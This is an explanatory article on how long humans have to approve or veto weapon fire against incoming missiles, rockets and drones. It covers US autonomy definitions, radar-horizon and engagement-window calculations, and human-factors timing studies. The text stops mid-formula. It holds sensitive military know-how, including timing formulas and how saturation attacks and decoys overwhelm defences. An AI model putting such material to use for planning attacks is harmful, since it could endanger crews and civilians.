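# Time-critical weapon decisions: human delay and the protection of one's own forces

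## What the trade-off is

A time-critical weapon decision is a choice whether to fire that must be made within seconds or minutes because an attack is already under way. These decisions arise mostly in defence against missiles, rockets, aircraft and drones. For example, a warship's radar may pick up an object flying low and fast towards the ship. The ship's computers calculate the object's course, classify it as a probable anti-ship missile and prepare an interceptor, but an officer must approve the launch. If the officer spends too long checking, the missile hits the ship and kills sailors. If the object is actually an airliner or a returning friendly aircraft, and the officer approves the launch immediately, the interceptor kills the people aboard. The crew can also set the ship's defences to fire without approval, which removes the officer's delay but also the officer's chance to catch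 a mistake.

Late fire means that a defence engages a real attack too late or not at all. Wrong fire means that it engages something that was not an attacker, such as a friendly or civilian aircraft. Better sensors can reduce both by giving earlier and clearer warning. The trade-off arises when the crew cannot improve the sensors and weapons any further that day and can only choose how long to wait.

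The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, has a term close to wrong fire but no separate glossary entry for an attack that got through. The term is "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It also covers unacceptable collateral damage. The nearest passage on the other error is under "failure", where the department explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

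### The steps of an engagement

Strictly, an engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to fire until the result. Several steps come before that decision, and soldiers call the whole run a "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain", as Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For a defence against an incoming weapon the steps are roughly these:

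- Detect: a radar, camera or other sensor registers an object.
- Track: software links successive detections into a track, meaning an object that the sensors are following, whether or not anyone has identified it.
- Identify: the crew or the software works out whether the track is an attacker, a friend or a civilian.
- Decide: a person, or a rule that a person has set, settles whether to fire and at which track first.
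- Fire: the weapon launches or shoots.
- Assess: the crew or the software checks whether the attacker is gone and whether a second shot is necessary.

A person can be involved at any of these points. Operators on one ship may handle identification themselves, while on another ship software does this and an officer only makes the decision. Each human check takes time and staff. Work gives the example of an American anti-armour bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, seconds before the warheads strike. The attacker would need 40 operators to have a person permit or abort each warhead.

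Whether a defence has time for human authorisation depends on two quantities. The engagement window is the time between detecting an attacker and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. Decision latency is the time a person or chain of command takes to authorise or refuse fire once the target is presented to them. In a hypothetical case where the window is 40 seconds and tracking and identification take 25, the officer has 15 seconds to decide. If the officer takes 20, any fire will come too late, even if the decision to fire is right. The problem is worse in a saturation attack, which uses more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one. An officer who needs five seconds per track can decide on only three tracks in those 15 seconds, which leaves no time for a decision on a fourth missile.

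### Approval, veto and preset authorisation

Approval means the weapon fires only after a person says yes. Veto means it fires unless a person stops it. Preset authorisation means a person decides in advance when the weapon may fire without further approval, for instance at anything above a certain speed that heads for the ship from a given direction.

Approval and veto differ in what happens when nobody acts. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026), a critique of how people talk about human oversight, treats it as a basic design choice whether the machine acts until someone halts it or waits for an instruction to act. An officer who hesitates under approval lets a real missile through, while one who hesitates under veto lets the interceptor launch, even if the track is an airliner. Veto does not give the officer more time to think, because they must still notice, judge and act within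 whatever pause the designers allow before launch.

Preset authorisation moves the judgement to a calmer time before the engagement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes this from a "finger on the button" during the engagement. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to secure moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons. The commander who sets the conditions has time to think and take advice, but has not seen the track that will later meet them, and an airliner in the wrong place may meet them too. Crews can also preset the conditions and keep a veto over each shot.

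### The US definitions and the quarrel over the "loop"

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the missile to its target by itself.

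The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these categories depend on the operator's role in selecting targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the American definition of autonomy an example of the "standard view", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. Lundgren and Wood also point out that its wording is broad enough to cover decades-old missile interception systems and landmines, although the US directive excludes mines.

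The semi-autonomous category comes closest to approval and the operator-supervised category to veto, but neither matches exactly. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even if nobody can call it back. One approval may also cover many shots, because an operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A type of aircraft does not count as a group, so a defence with standing permission to shoot at anything that flies like a cruise missile is autonomous under the American definition, however carefully a commander wrote the permission.

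Officials, journalists and scholars more often speak of a human "in the loop", which roughly means that the person must approve a shot, or "on the loop", which roughly means that the person can veto it. Wilson and colleagues trace the term to early work on supervising robots, in which sensors sent signals to a controller and the controller sent instructions back to the moving parts. A person who joined that circuit was literally in a loop. In everyday speech, though, someone "in the loop" receives information and need not act on it, so the phrase blurs the difference between knowing about a shot and controlling it.

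Writers also disagree about which weapons each label covers. The Congressional Research Service equates semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop". *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, equates them with "on the loop" and gives the example of a self-aiming rifle that automatically times the shot after a person has picked the target. That rifle is also semi-autonomous under the American definitions, so the Congressional Research Service's reading would put the person "in the loop". The encyclopedia entry classes Phalanx, the US Navy's rapid-fire gun against missiles, as "out of the loop", while Work classes air defences with an automatic mode as "on the loop".

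The same hardware is sometimes given different labels. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which means the operator must approve an attack.

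Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, would drop the loop labels altogether. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that they suggest continuous supervision of each weapon, which even ordinary guided missiles lack, and that they confuse the commander who authorises a mission with the operator who authorises a shot. Two recent official statements illustrate the confusion. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official says that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The targeting doctrine described in the same report defines "in the loop" as a human initiating the action, and describes a future move to systems in which AI initiates it "with human monitoring". The official's sentence could be true of a force whose guns fire by themselves, so long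 as someone had made the "critical" decision beforehand. The terms "approval" and "veto" are harder to use this loosely, because anyone who uses them has to say what happens when nobody acts.

### Whose lives are at stake

The protected force is the people the weapon is there to defend, such as its own operators, the rest of a ship's crew, or troops at a base who may be asleep when a drone arrives. Firing too late can kill them, as well as civilians if the defence also covers a town. Firing at the wrong target can kill friendly aircrew or passengers on civilian aircraft. Work notes that a quick return to human control matters especially when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. Even a correct shot can kill, since debris from an intercepted target may fall on inhabited areas, as Lundgren and Wood observe. In a letter to the Department of Defense about the coming revision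 of its directive, which his office announced in 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would protect US servicemembers, allied militaries and host-nation civilians. People in all of these groups can die from either error. However, an officer who waits usually shares the danger with the rest of the crew, while a hasty officer may kill passengers who had no part in the decision.

Autonomy can protect soldiers by firing sooner, and this is the kind of protection the trade-off concerns. It can also protect them by letting them stay away from the front. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, in The National Law Review, summarises US Army plans of October 2026 that include autonomous combat vehicles, resupply boats and breaching systems, which open a path through obstacles. An uncrewed resupply boat spares its would-be crew even if every weapon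 in the army waits for approval, whereas Phalanx defends a crew that is on board. Evidence that robots keep soldiers out of range therefore does not show that human approval leads to soldiers' deaths. The two kinds of protection are still connected, because operators at a distance depend on communications that an enemy can jam, and they cannot approve anything while the link is down. Horowitz gives such disruption as a reason for wanting autonomous weapons.

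### Late authorisation and its look-alikes

Slow authorisation is only one cause of late fire, and *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) isolates it in a computer simulation. Simulated air and ground robots confirm an intruder and then need a supervisor's authorisation before their mission can start. The researchers delayed that authorisation by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds and ran each delay 20 times. The mission went ahead in every run with a delay of up to 10 seconds, but in none with a delay of 20 seconds. The camera could reconfirm the intruder for only about 8.5 seconds, and each confirmation expired after a set time, so no valid threat remained on record when the 20-second authorisation arrived. A longer expiry time would give the supervisor longer to deliberate, at the risk of acting on outdated evidence. The exact cut-off depends on the simulation's geometry and settings, and it is not an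 estimate of how long a real crew has.

A useful test for a real attack is to ask whether it would still have succeeded if permission to fire had come instantly. If so, something else caused the losses. Perhaps no sensor detected the drone, or the base had no weapon that could stop it. Perhaps the sensors worked but no alarm sounded, so troops who could have reached a shelter stayed where they were. In other cases, radar detects the drone late, which leaves less time to engage it, and a delay in deciding that would otherwise have been harmless becomes fatal. Either better sensors or a quicker decision might then have prevented the deaths.

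"Approval" can also mean permission to own and install a weapon, which is separate from permission to fire it. In autumn 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials are to cut the authorisation process for tested systems from months to days or weeks, and if an authority has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The memorandum leaves the rules for operational use unchanged. A base still waiting for permission to install a weapon may have nothing to fire, however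 quickly its duty officer decides.

### From SAGE to counter-drone weapons

The United States began automating its air defences as the threat from the air grew. Work traces the development from the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, through the fear of atomic bombers that followed, to SAGE, the semi-automated ground environment that directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. Its computers turned reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range; the operators then gave the order. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units. In 1956 the navy began work on a smaller, related system for its task forces, the Naval Tactical Data System. Phalanx followed in 1980, with an automatic mode for attacks too numerous for a person to track and engage. Horowitz reports its use against Houthi missiles in the Red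 Sea in recent years. During the 1980s the army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis brought the same supervised automation to larger missile defences. Cheap drones have since made the problem one for ordinary bases as well as warships and missile batteries. When Military Times published *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), it was also carrying news of AI-driven drone defences that troops had developed themselves and an AI-powered shotgun that airmen had designed for use when all other defences have missed.

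## How many seconds an attack leaves for a decision

The time a person has to decide depends on how far away the sensors detect the attacker, how fast it approaches and how early the defence must fire. For a radar on a ship, the Earth's curvature limits the first of these. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile flying just above the waves stays hidden until it crosses the radar horizon. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses the common approximation

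R ≈ 4.12 × (√a + √h)

where R is the distance to the horizon in kilometres, a is the height of the antenna in metres and h is the height of the missile in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the sea can first see a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27.6 km away.

### From detection to the last useful shot

The crew must fire well before the missile arrives, because the interceptor needs time to fly out. Suppose the interception has to happen at a distance K or farther, since the wreckage of a missile destroyed any closer could still hit the ship. An interceptor with speed u takes K/u seconds to get there. Meanwhile the missile, with speed v, covers a distance of v × K/u. When the interceptor leaves, the missile can therefore be no closer than

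F = K + vK/u = K(1 + v/u)

The engagement window is the time the missile needs to fly from R to F. Part of it goes to the machines, which have to form a track, classify it and ready the weapon. If this takes p seconds, the time left for a person is

T = (R − F)/v − p

The formula assumes constant speeds, a missile that flies straight at the ship and an interceptor that starts from the ship.

As an example, let K be 2 km, u 900 metres per second and p ten seconds. Boord and Hoffman also use a reaction time of ten seconds in the worked examples in *Missile Defense Problem*. Ten seconds is not unreasonably long, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists Britain's Rapier missile system as taking six seconds from detection to launch.

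- At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, F is 2.7 km and the window is 83 seconds. About 73 seconds remain for a person.
- At 850 metres per second, F is 3.9 km and the window is 28 seconds. About 18 seconds remain.

The second missile is less than three times as fast as the first but leaves only a quarter of the time for a decision, because processing takes ten seconds in both cases. The time left also depends on K. If the captain wants every interception at least 10 km away, the slower missile leaves 38 seconds and the faster one leaves none.

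Times for real missiles fall in the same range. Smith calculated flight profiles for 19 missile types attacking a destroyer with its antenna 17 metres up. The French Exocet MM38 takes about 79 seconds from the horizon to impact, one version of the Russian Sizzler 31 seconds and one version of the Russian Sunburn 24 seconds. With the same illustrative interceptor and processing time, a person would have about 60 seconds to decide when facing the Exocet, 16 for the Sizzler and 9 for the Sunburn.

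A higher antenna can detect missiles farther away, but space at the top of a mast is limited. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same sea-skimming missile from 235 km. At 300 metres per second, the missile would take more than 12 minutes to cover that distance, and the ship's crew could use that time if the aircraft could pass its tracks to the ship. The crew would gain that much time only if the missile were launched from at least that far away. The Exocet MM38 has a range of only 40 km, so against it the aircraft would add at most about 50 seconds.

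### Late detection, clutter and the second shot

All of these figures assume that the radar picks up the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. Smith's calculations support this for good conditions, giving each of the 19 missiles at least a 99.7% chance of detection at the horizon, but they include only the missile's size and distance. Near a coast the radar also receives clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from land, waves and rain. Boord and Hoffman explain that software can remove much of it by looking for fast-moving objects, but what remains can hide a weak echo. Jamming has a similar effect. A radar beam reflected off the sea can also cancel the direct echo, so the track fades out for part of the approach.

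Missile designers can make the echo weaker as well. A radar echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so if a missile reflects a sixteenth as much energy, a given radar can detect it at only half the distance. If clutter, jamming or a weak echo prevents a firm track until the missile is 15 km away, the time left for a person to decide in the illustrative case drops from 73 to 31 seconds for the slower missile, and from 18 to 3 seconds for the faster one.

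Crews also want time for a second shot. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success and the shots are independent, a second shot cuts the share of missiles that get through from 30% to 9%. In shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires, checks the result and fires again only if the missile is still coming. Smith allows ten seconds between shots, so the first interception attempt must happen while the missile is still more than ten seconds' flight from the last firing distance.

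In the illustrative case, this moves the first interception out to 5.7 km for the slower missile and 12.4 km for the faster one. The crew then has 57 seconds to decide on the first shot at the slower missile. Against the faster one, they would have to fire about six seconds before the machines had finished processing, so they cannot check whether the first shot hit before firing a second. They can instead launch two interceptors a few seconds apart, which takes little extra time but uses up the second interceptor even when the first one hits.

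A slow decision can do harm even when there is still time to fire. In one of Boord and Hoffman's examples, an attacker at three times the speed of sound comes into view 56 km away and covers about 10 km during the ten-second reaction time. An interceptor at the speed of sound then meets it 11 km from the radar. Another ten seconds of human review would reduce that distance to less than 9 km, which would still allow a first shot but leave less room for another if it missed. Smith finds six chances to shoot at the Sardine, a subsonic missile, and only three at the Sizzler, although both have a range of about 40 km.

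### How the threats compare

The same calculation gives rough times for other attacks. The cases in the table are illustrative, and a different detection distance would change the times.

| Attack | Assumed case | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank rocket | fired from 100 m away | none |
| Mortar bomb | climbs to 250 m | about 4 seconds |
| Mortar bomb | climbs to 1,000 m | about 19 seconds |
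| Hypersonic missile | skims the sea | less than 1 second |
| Hypersonic missile | flies high, detected at 167 km | about 70 seconds |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 850 m/s | about 18 seconds |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | about 73 seconds |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range | local radar detects it at 100 km | about 30 seconds |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range | satellite reports the launch at once | about 3.5 minutes |
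| Jet-powered drone | 500 km/h, detected at 20 km | about 2 minutes |
| Propeller drone | 185 km/h, detected at 20 km | about 5.5 minutes |

The clearest case is an anti-tank rocket fired at a vehicle. According to SlashGear's *Tank Trophy System Explained*, such a rocket can cover almost 275 metres in a second, so one fired from 100 metres away can arrive in under 0.4 seconds. Vehicles defend themselves with active protection systems, which detect the rocket and destroy or deflect it just before impact. Dean (2024), in *Active protection systems*, reports the makers' figures for how fast two of these systems react. Rheinmetall's StrikeShield takes 560 microseconds, in which the rocket travels about 15 centimetres, and Thales's Diamant takes under 0.1 seconds, in which it travels up to about 27 metres.

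According to a 2016 Congressional Research Service report cited by SIPRI, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the system could stop one launched from within 10 metres. SIPRI concludes that humans can neither authorise nor supervise the individual shot at these speeds. The crew can switch the system off, but the only useful human decision for any particular rocket is the earlier one to switch the system on.

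It is less clear how much time mortar bombs and short-range rockets leave for a decision. The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan having "just seconds to take cover", and Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack* describes a gun built to destroy the round in its final seconds. Neither gives a full timeline. The gun has to fire late because its range is short, but the radar may have found the round earlier. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb that climbs to 1,000 metres takes about 29 seconds to go up and come down. If detection and tracking take five seconds, and the gun must fire at least five seconds before impact, about 19 seconds remain for a decision. A bomb that climbs to only 250 metres leaves about four. A crew might therefore have time for a quick yes or no on some mortar bombs but not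 on others.

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that physics rather than doctrine sets the time available for a decision in both of these cases. This is true of a rocket fired from across the street but only partly true of a warship, because people choose how high to mount the radar, how far away an interception must happen to count as safe, and whether to keep time for a second shot.

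The time a hypersonic missile leaves for human approval depends on where it is detected and intercepted as well as on its speed, although such missiles are often treated as leaving no time at all. In Defence Procurement International's *Autonomous Decision-Making*, a technical sales manager at MASS, an electronic warfare company, says that anti-ship missiles flying at about 2,000 metres per second will make responses with a person in the loop too slow. If such a missile skimmed the sea, the illustrative ship would have less than a second for a person to decide. But a missile at high altitude clears the horizon hundreds of kilometres away, so the radar's power sets the limit. Smith lists the destroyer's main radar with a range of 167 km, which would leave about 70 seconds if the interception could still happen at 2 km, or about 41 seconds if it happened at 20 km. Cowen and Williams (2021),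 in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer designs in which the operator actively consents, with an exception when the time available approaches zero, but they do not say how many seconds count as near zero.

A ballistic missile can leave a crew minutes to decide, or much less, depending on when they learn of it. A missile with a range of 300 km takes about four minutes to arrive on its most efficient path, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature. A crew that learns of the launch immediately can use most of this time. If they rely on a local radar that first detects the missile 100 km away, it arrives a little over a minute later. If an interceptor must meet it at 15 km, they then have about half a minute to decide.

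Attack drones are much slower. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) gives a top speed of about 185 km/h for the Geran-2, Russia's propeller-driven version of the Iranian Shahed drone. The jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 reach 500 and 600 km/h. If the drone is detected at 20 km and the interceptor is the same as before, the time a person has to decide falls from about five and a half minutes for the Geran-2 to about two minutes for the Geran-4 and a little over a minute and a half for the Geran-5. Even the Geran-5 leaves more time than any of the sea-skimming missiles above.

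These minutes depend on early detection. If hills or clutter hide a Geran-2 until it is 2.5 km from a base, and the defence must hit it 2 km out, the ten seconds the machines need take up all the available time. If the defence has a gun that can safely engage the drone at 500 metres, operators would still have about 28 seconds to decide. Late detection can therefore make a slow drone as urgent as a fast missile that was detected early.

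Ukraine now faces the whole range of attack speeds at once. Its air force intercepted 2,722 propeller-driven Shahed drones, 1,935 jet-powered ones, eight Iskander-M or KN-23 ballistic missiles and eight Zircon missiles in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026). Because these figures count interceptions rather than launches, they probably understate the share of attackers that are hardest to stop. Still, most of the intercepted attackers were slow enough to leave minutes for a decision, at least when they came one at a time.

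The lower interception rate for jet drones is weak evidence that people decided too slowly. Fakti.bg's *Russia surprises Ukraine with jet drones*, which summarises Western press reports, gives a rate of 50 to 60% for jets and over 90% for older Shaheds. It also says jets can fly at up to 10 km, above the reach of machine-gun teams. Many of Ukraine's interceptors are themselves drones, and in a July test described in Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*, several became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h. An interceptor slower than its target can meet it head-on but cannot catch it from behind, so the chance to intercept ends when the jet passes the launch site. With such an interceptor, instant permission to fire would help only if it was already in the right place.

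### Saturation

Now suppose that 20 tracks appear together instead of one at a time, and the crew has 60 seconds to decide on all of them. If each review takes ten seconds, one operator can review six tracks. The other 14 reach the deadline without review, and the system fires at none of them if it needs approval, or at all of them if it fires unless vetoed. To review every track in time, the operator could spend no more than three seconds on each, or four operators would have to divide the tracks among themselves without overlap or delay. Approving tracks in groups would be quicker, but nobody would check each one separately.

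An attacker can make up for slow drones by sending more of them. A single Geran-2 in the earlier case leaves about 338 seconds, which is plenty for one decision. If 50 arrive together, one operator taking ten seconds over each can review 33, and 17 go unreviewed. If the 50 are the faster Geran-4, the operator can review only 11.

The same can happen when drones arrive one at a time. If a new Geran-2 appears every eight seconds and each review takes ten, the operator falls two seconds further behind with every drone. After about 22 minutes, the wait would exceed the 338 seconds available for each drone, and every decision from then on would come too late.

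Daily and monthly totals are a poor guide to whether a defence is saturated. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones at Ukraine in May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent, or about one every six minutes on average. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) reports 74 jet-powered drones over twelve and a half hours on 3 November, or about one every ten minutes. A single operator could review either stream if the drones arrived at even intervals, and in practice many units share the work. A unit is at risk when a large share of the drones reach its sector within a few minutes, which national totals do not show.

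Attackers can also fill the queue with objects that pose little danger themselves. The 112 drones in a raid on the night of 25 November 2026 included Parody-type decoys, according to UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 112 drones, half of them jet-powered* (2026). Boord and Hoffman describe an electronic version, in which a jammer on the missile records the radar's pulse and sends it back after a delay, so false targets seem to follow the real one at the same speed. If half of the 20 tracks are false and the operator cannot tell which, the six reviews will cover three real missiles on average.

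Removing the person would solve only part of the problem. A retired commander interviewed in The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander on the Challenges of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* (2026) gives two reasons why attacks get through American and allied defences: the vast number of Iranian missiles, drones and rockets, and the fact that Iran already knows where its targets are. Dean warns that cheap weapons may overwhelm vehicle protection systems or exhaust their ammunition, even though no person slows those systems down. Boord and Hoffman regard missiles that arrive together from several directions as the worst case, partly because most launchers release interceptors one after another. At one launch every five seconds, a ship could fire about twelve interceptors in the 60 seconds above. Removing human review would therefore raise the number of tracks engaged from six to about twelve,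 and the other eight would still get through.

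## How long a person needs to decide

An officer who has 18 seconds to decide about a supersonic missile has less than that to weigh the decision. The officer first has to notice the alert, find the track on the screen, work out what it is and where it is heading, and check its identity. Some officers must then consult a superior. Someone then has to press the button or give the order, and if that person is far from the weapon, the signal takes time to travel.

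Researchers have timed several of these steps, though mostly outside air defence. Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how quickly people take in a traffic scene and collected figures from earlier driving studies (*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, 2017). Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan timed volunteers who classified objects on a simulated radar screen (*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, 2025). Bryant and Smith tested identification aids for infantry and described how fast existing aids work (*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, 2011).

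| Step | Time | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | about 0.5 s | drivers look up from another activity | Lu and colleagues |
| Perceiving | about 7 to 12 s | viewers learn the number and positions of four to six cars | Lu and colleagues |
| Understanding | at least 8 s | drivers spot a hidden hazard as well as if they had been driving all along | Lu and colleagues |
| Foreseeing | 20 s or more | viewers judge the relative speeds of cars | Lu and colleagues |
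| Checking identity electronically | under 1 s | a device on one vehicle queries another vehicle | Bryant and Smith |
| Checking identity by hand | 9 to 15 s | volunteers follow a checklist for one radar object | Kaza and colleagues |
| Acting | about 1.5 s | drivers put their hands on the wheel, counted from the alert | Lu and colleagues |
| Signal delay | several minutes | networks report where friendly units are | Bryant and Smith |

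These times overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The 1.5 seconds for acting, for example, start at the alert and include the half second for looking up. The radio signal adds little delay. Even a relay through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, takes about a quarter of a second each way. The delay of minutes occurs because a network has to gather position reports from many units and send out a combined picture.

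None of these experiments included consultation with a superior. Consultation is unlikely to be quick, because the superior starts later and also has to understand the situation. If an operator takes 12 seconds to classify a track and five to report it, and the superior then takes seven to decide, neither person has been slow, but the total of 24 seconds is too long for the supersonic missile.

### Situation awareness and the seven-second mark

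Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you well enough to act. Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, divides it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For an officer on a ship, perception means seeing that a track is low, fast and closing. Comprehension means realising that it came from the direction of an enemy launcher and is nowhere near an air route. Projection means predicting whether it will hit the ship in about a minute or pass behind it.

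Lu and colleagues mainly tested the first level. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, and each person watched 24. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked each one as slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own.

Participants did better with longer clips, but they learned some things sooner than others. They were not significantly better at judging the number of cars after 20 seconds than after seven, and they stopped improving at placing the cars after about 12 seconds. Their judgement of speed was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can watch how they move. Participants' own sense of whether they had seen enough was a poor guide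 to their performance, because those who felt short of time did not necessarily do worse.

People also cite a three-second threshold, but the evidence for it is weaker. In Lu and colleagues' data, participants placed cars in the correct lane more accurately with three seconds than with one, and did not improve significantly with more time. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key once they felt able to take over safely. The shortest time was three seconds, and 12 was generally enough. Neither result shows that people with less than three seconds decide badly. The closest evidence for that comes from an earlier simulator study by Mok and colleagues. Few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, and those with five or eight seconds did considerably better.

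Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses both the three-second and seven-second figures to argue for a five-second minimum before lethal engagements, and describes three seconds as the minimum for situation awareness. Lu and colleagues set no such minimum and warned against any general recommendation, because the time needed depended heavily on how complex the traffic was. The seven-second figure also needs care. In *Take over!*, a later study, Lu, Happee and de Winter write that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, but the participants in the 2017 study had no distractions.

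*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, a simulator study by Samuel and colleagues, comes closer to the second level. Some drivers drove throughout, while others took over from the automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Those who took over needed at least eight seconds to detect a possible pedestrian as reliably as the others.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over from the automation sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they had already practised a takeover and when the alert was a sound or a vibration. Drivers with a handheld device took longer. How long people take therefore depends partly on how long they think they have, but hurrying can make their response worse. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues,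 drivers with five seconds to avoid an obstacle braked and steered more abruptly than those with seven.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread of times rises with the average. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals may take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. The same would hold for missile defence. Suppose officers take ten seconds on average, with a standard deviation of four seconds and a roughly normal distribution. A ten-second window would then be long enough only half the time, and a commander who wants 95% of decisions made in time would have to allow almost 17 seconds.

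### Classifying tracks against the clock

Kaza and colleagues' experiment resembles air defence more closely. Participants clicked on dots on a simulated radar screen to see details such as each object's speed, altitude, origin and reply to an identification signal. They then followed a decision tree to label the object hostile or harmless. Someone who followed the tree without error would label 87% of hostile objects and 4.6% of harmless ones as hostile.

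In 24 rounds of two minutes, the participants faced 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and the computer labelled any they had not classified at random. A simple model came within about ten percentage points of the measured accuracy. It assumes that the operator takes 12 seconds per object and so classifies up to ten with the tree, while the computer labels the rest at random. With 15 objects, the model gives a detection rate of about 75% and a false alarm rate of about 20%. Most of the extra errors come from objects the operator did not reach. The researchers excluded ten of the 28 participants because they had finished less than 55% of their tasks, so the results describe the faster ones.

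Cowen and Williams prefer approval to veto because it keeps the operator engaged, but they base this on general research on automation, not on an experiment comparing the two. Kaza and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. The table assumes that the operator reviews ten tracks in two minutes as accurately as the decision tree, that every refusal arrives in time, and that the weapon engages unreviewed tracks only under veto.

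| Tracks in two minutes | Approval: attackers not engaged | Approval: harmless tracks engaged | Veto: attackers not engaged | Veto: harmless tracks engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| 12 | 28% | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| 15 | 42% | 3% | 9% | 36% |
| 20 | 57% | 2% | 7% | 52% |

In this calculation, requiring the operator's approval and giving the operator a veto produce the same results as long as the operator can keep up. Beyond ten tracks, approval leads to more late fire and a veto leads to more mistaken fire, even though the operator performs equally well in both cases.

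Operators can also decide faster by checking less. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second. They found 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones, compared with 98% and 74% when they had unlimited time. A quick approval is likewise most reliable when a track is plainly a missile, but software can probably recognise such a track without help. It is less reliable when the track is an airliner that has strayed from its route, which is where a human check might save lives.

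### Identification with old positions

Bryant and Smith studied a different kind of delay, using a modified video game. Their subjects played a soldier at a checkpoint who had to shoot enemies and spare friends. In the first experiment, 24 people played without an aid, with a device on the rifle that lit up when aimed at a friend, and with a handheld map of friendly positions. With either aid, they shot at a larger share of the enemies and a smaller share of the friends.

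In the second experiment, another 24 people used only the map. In two of the four rounds, the map showed positions that were ten seconds old. Subjects still shot at more than 90% of the enemies, but they also shot at significantly more friends. Warning them about the lag did not help.

Bryant and Smith used a standard measure of how well someone can tell two things apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

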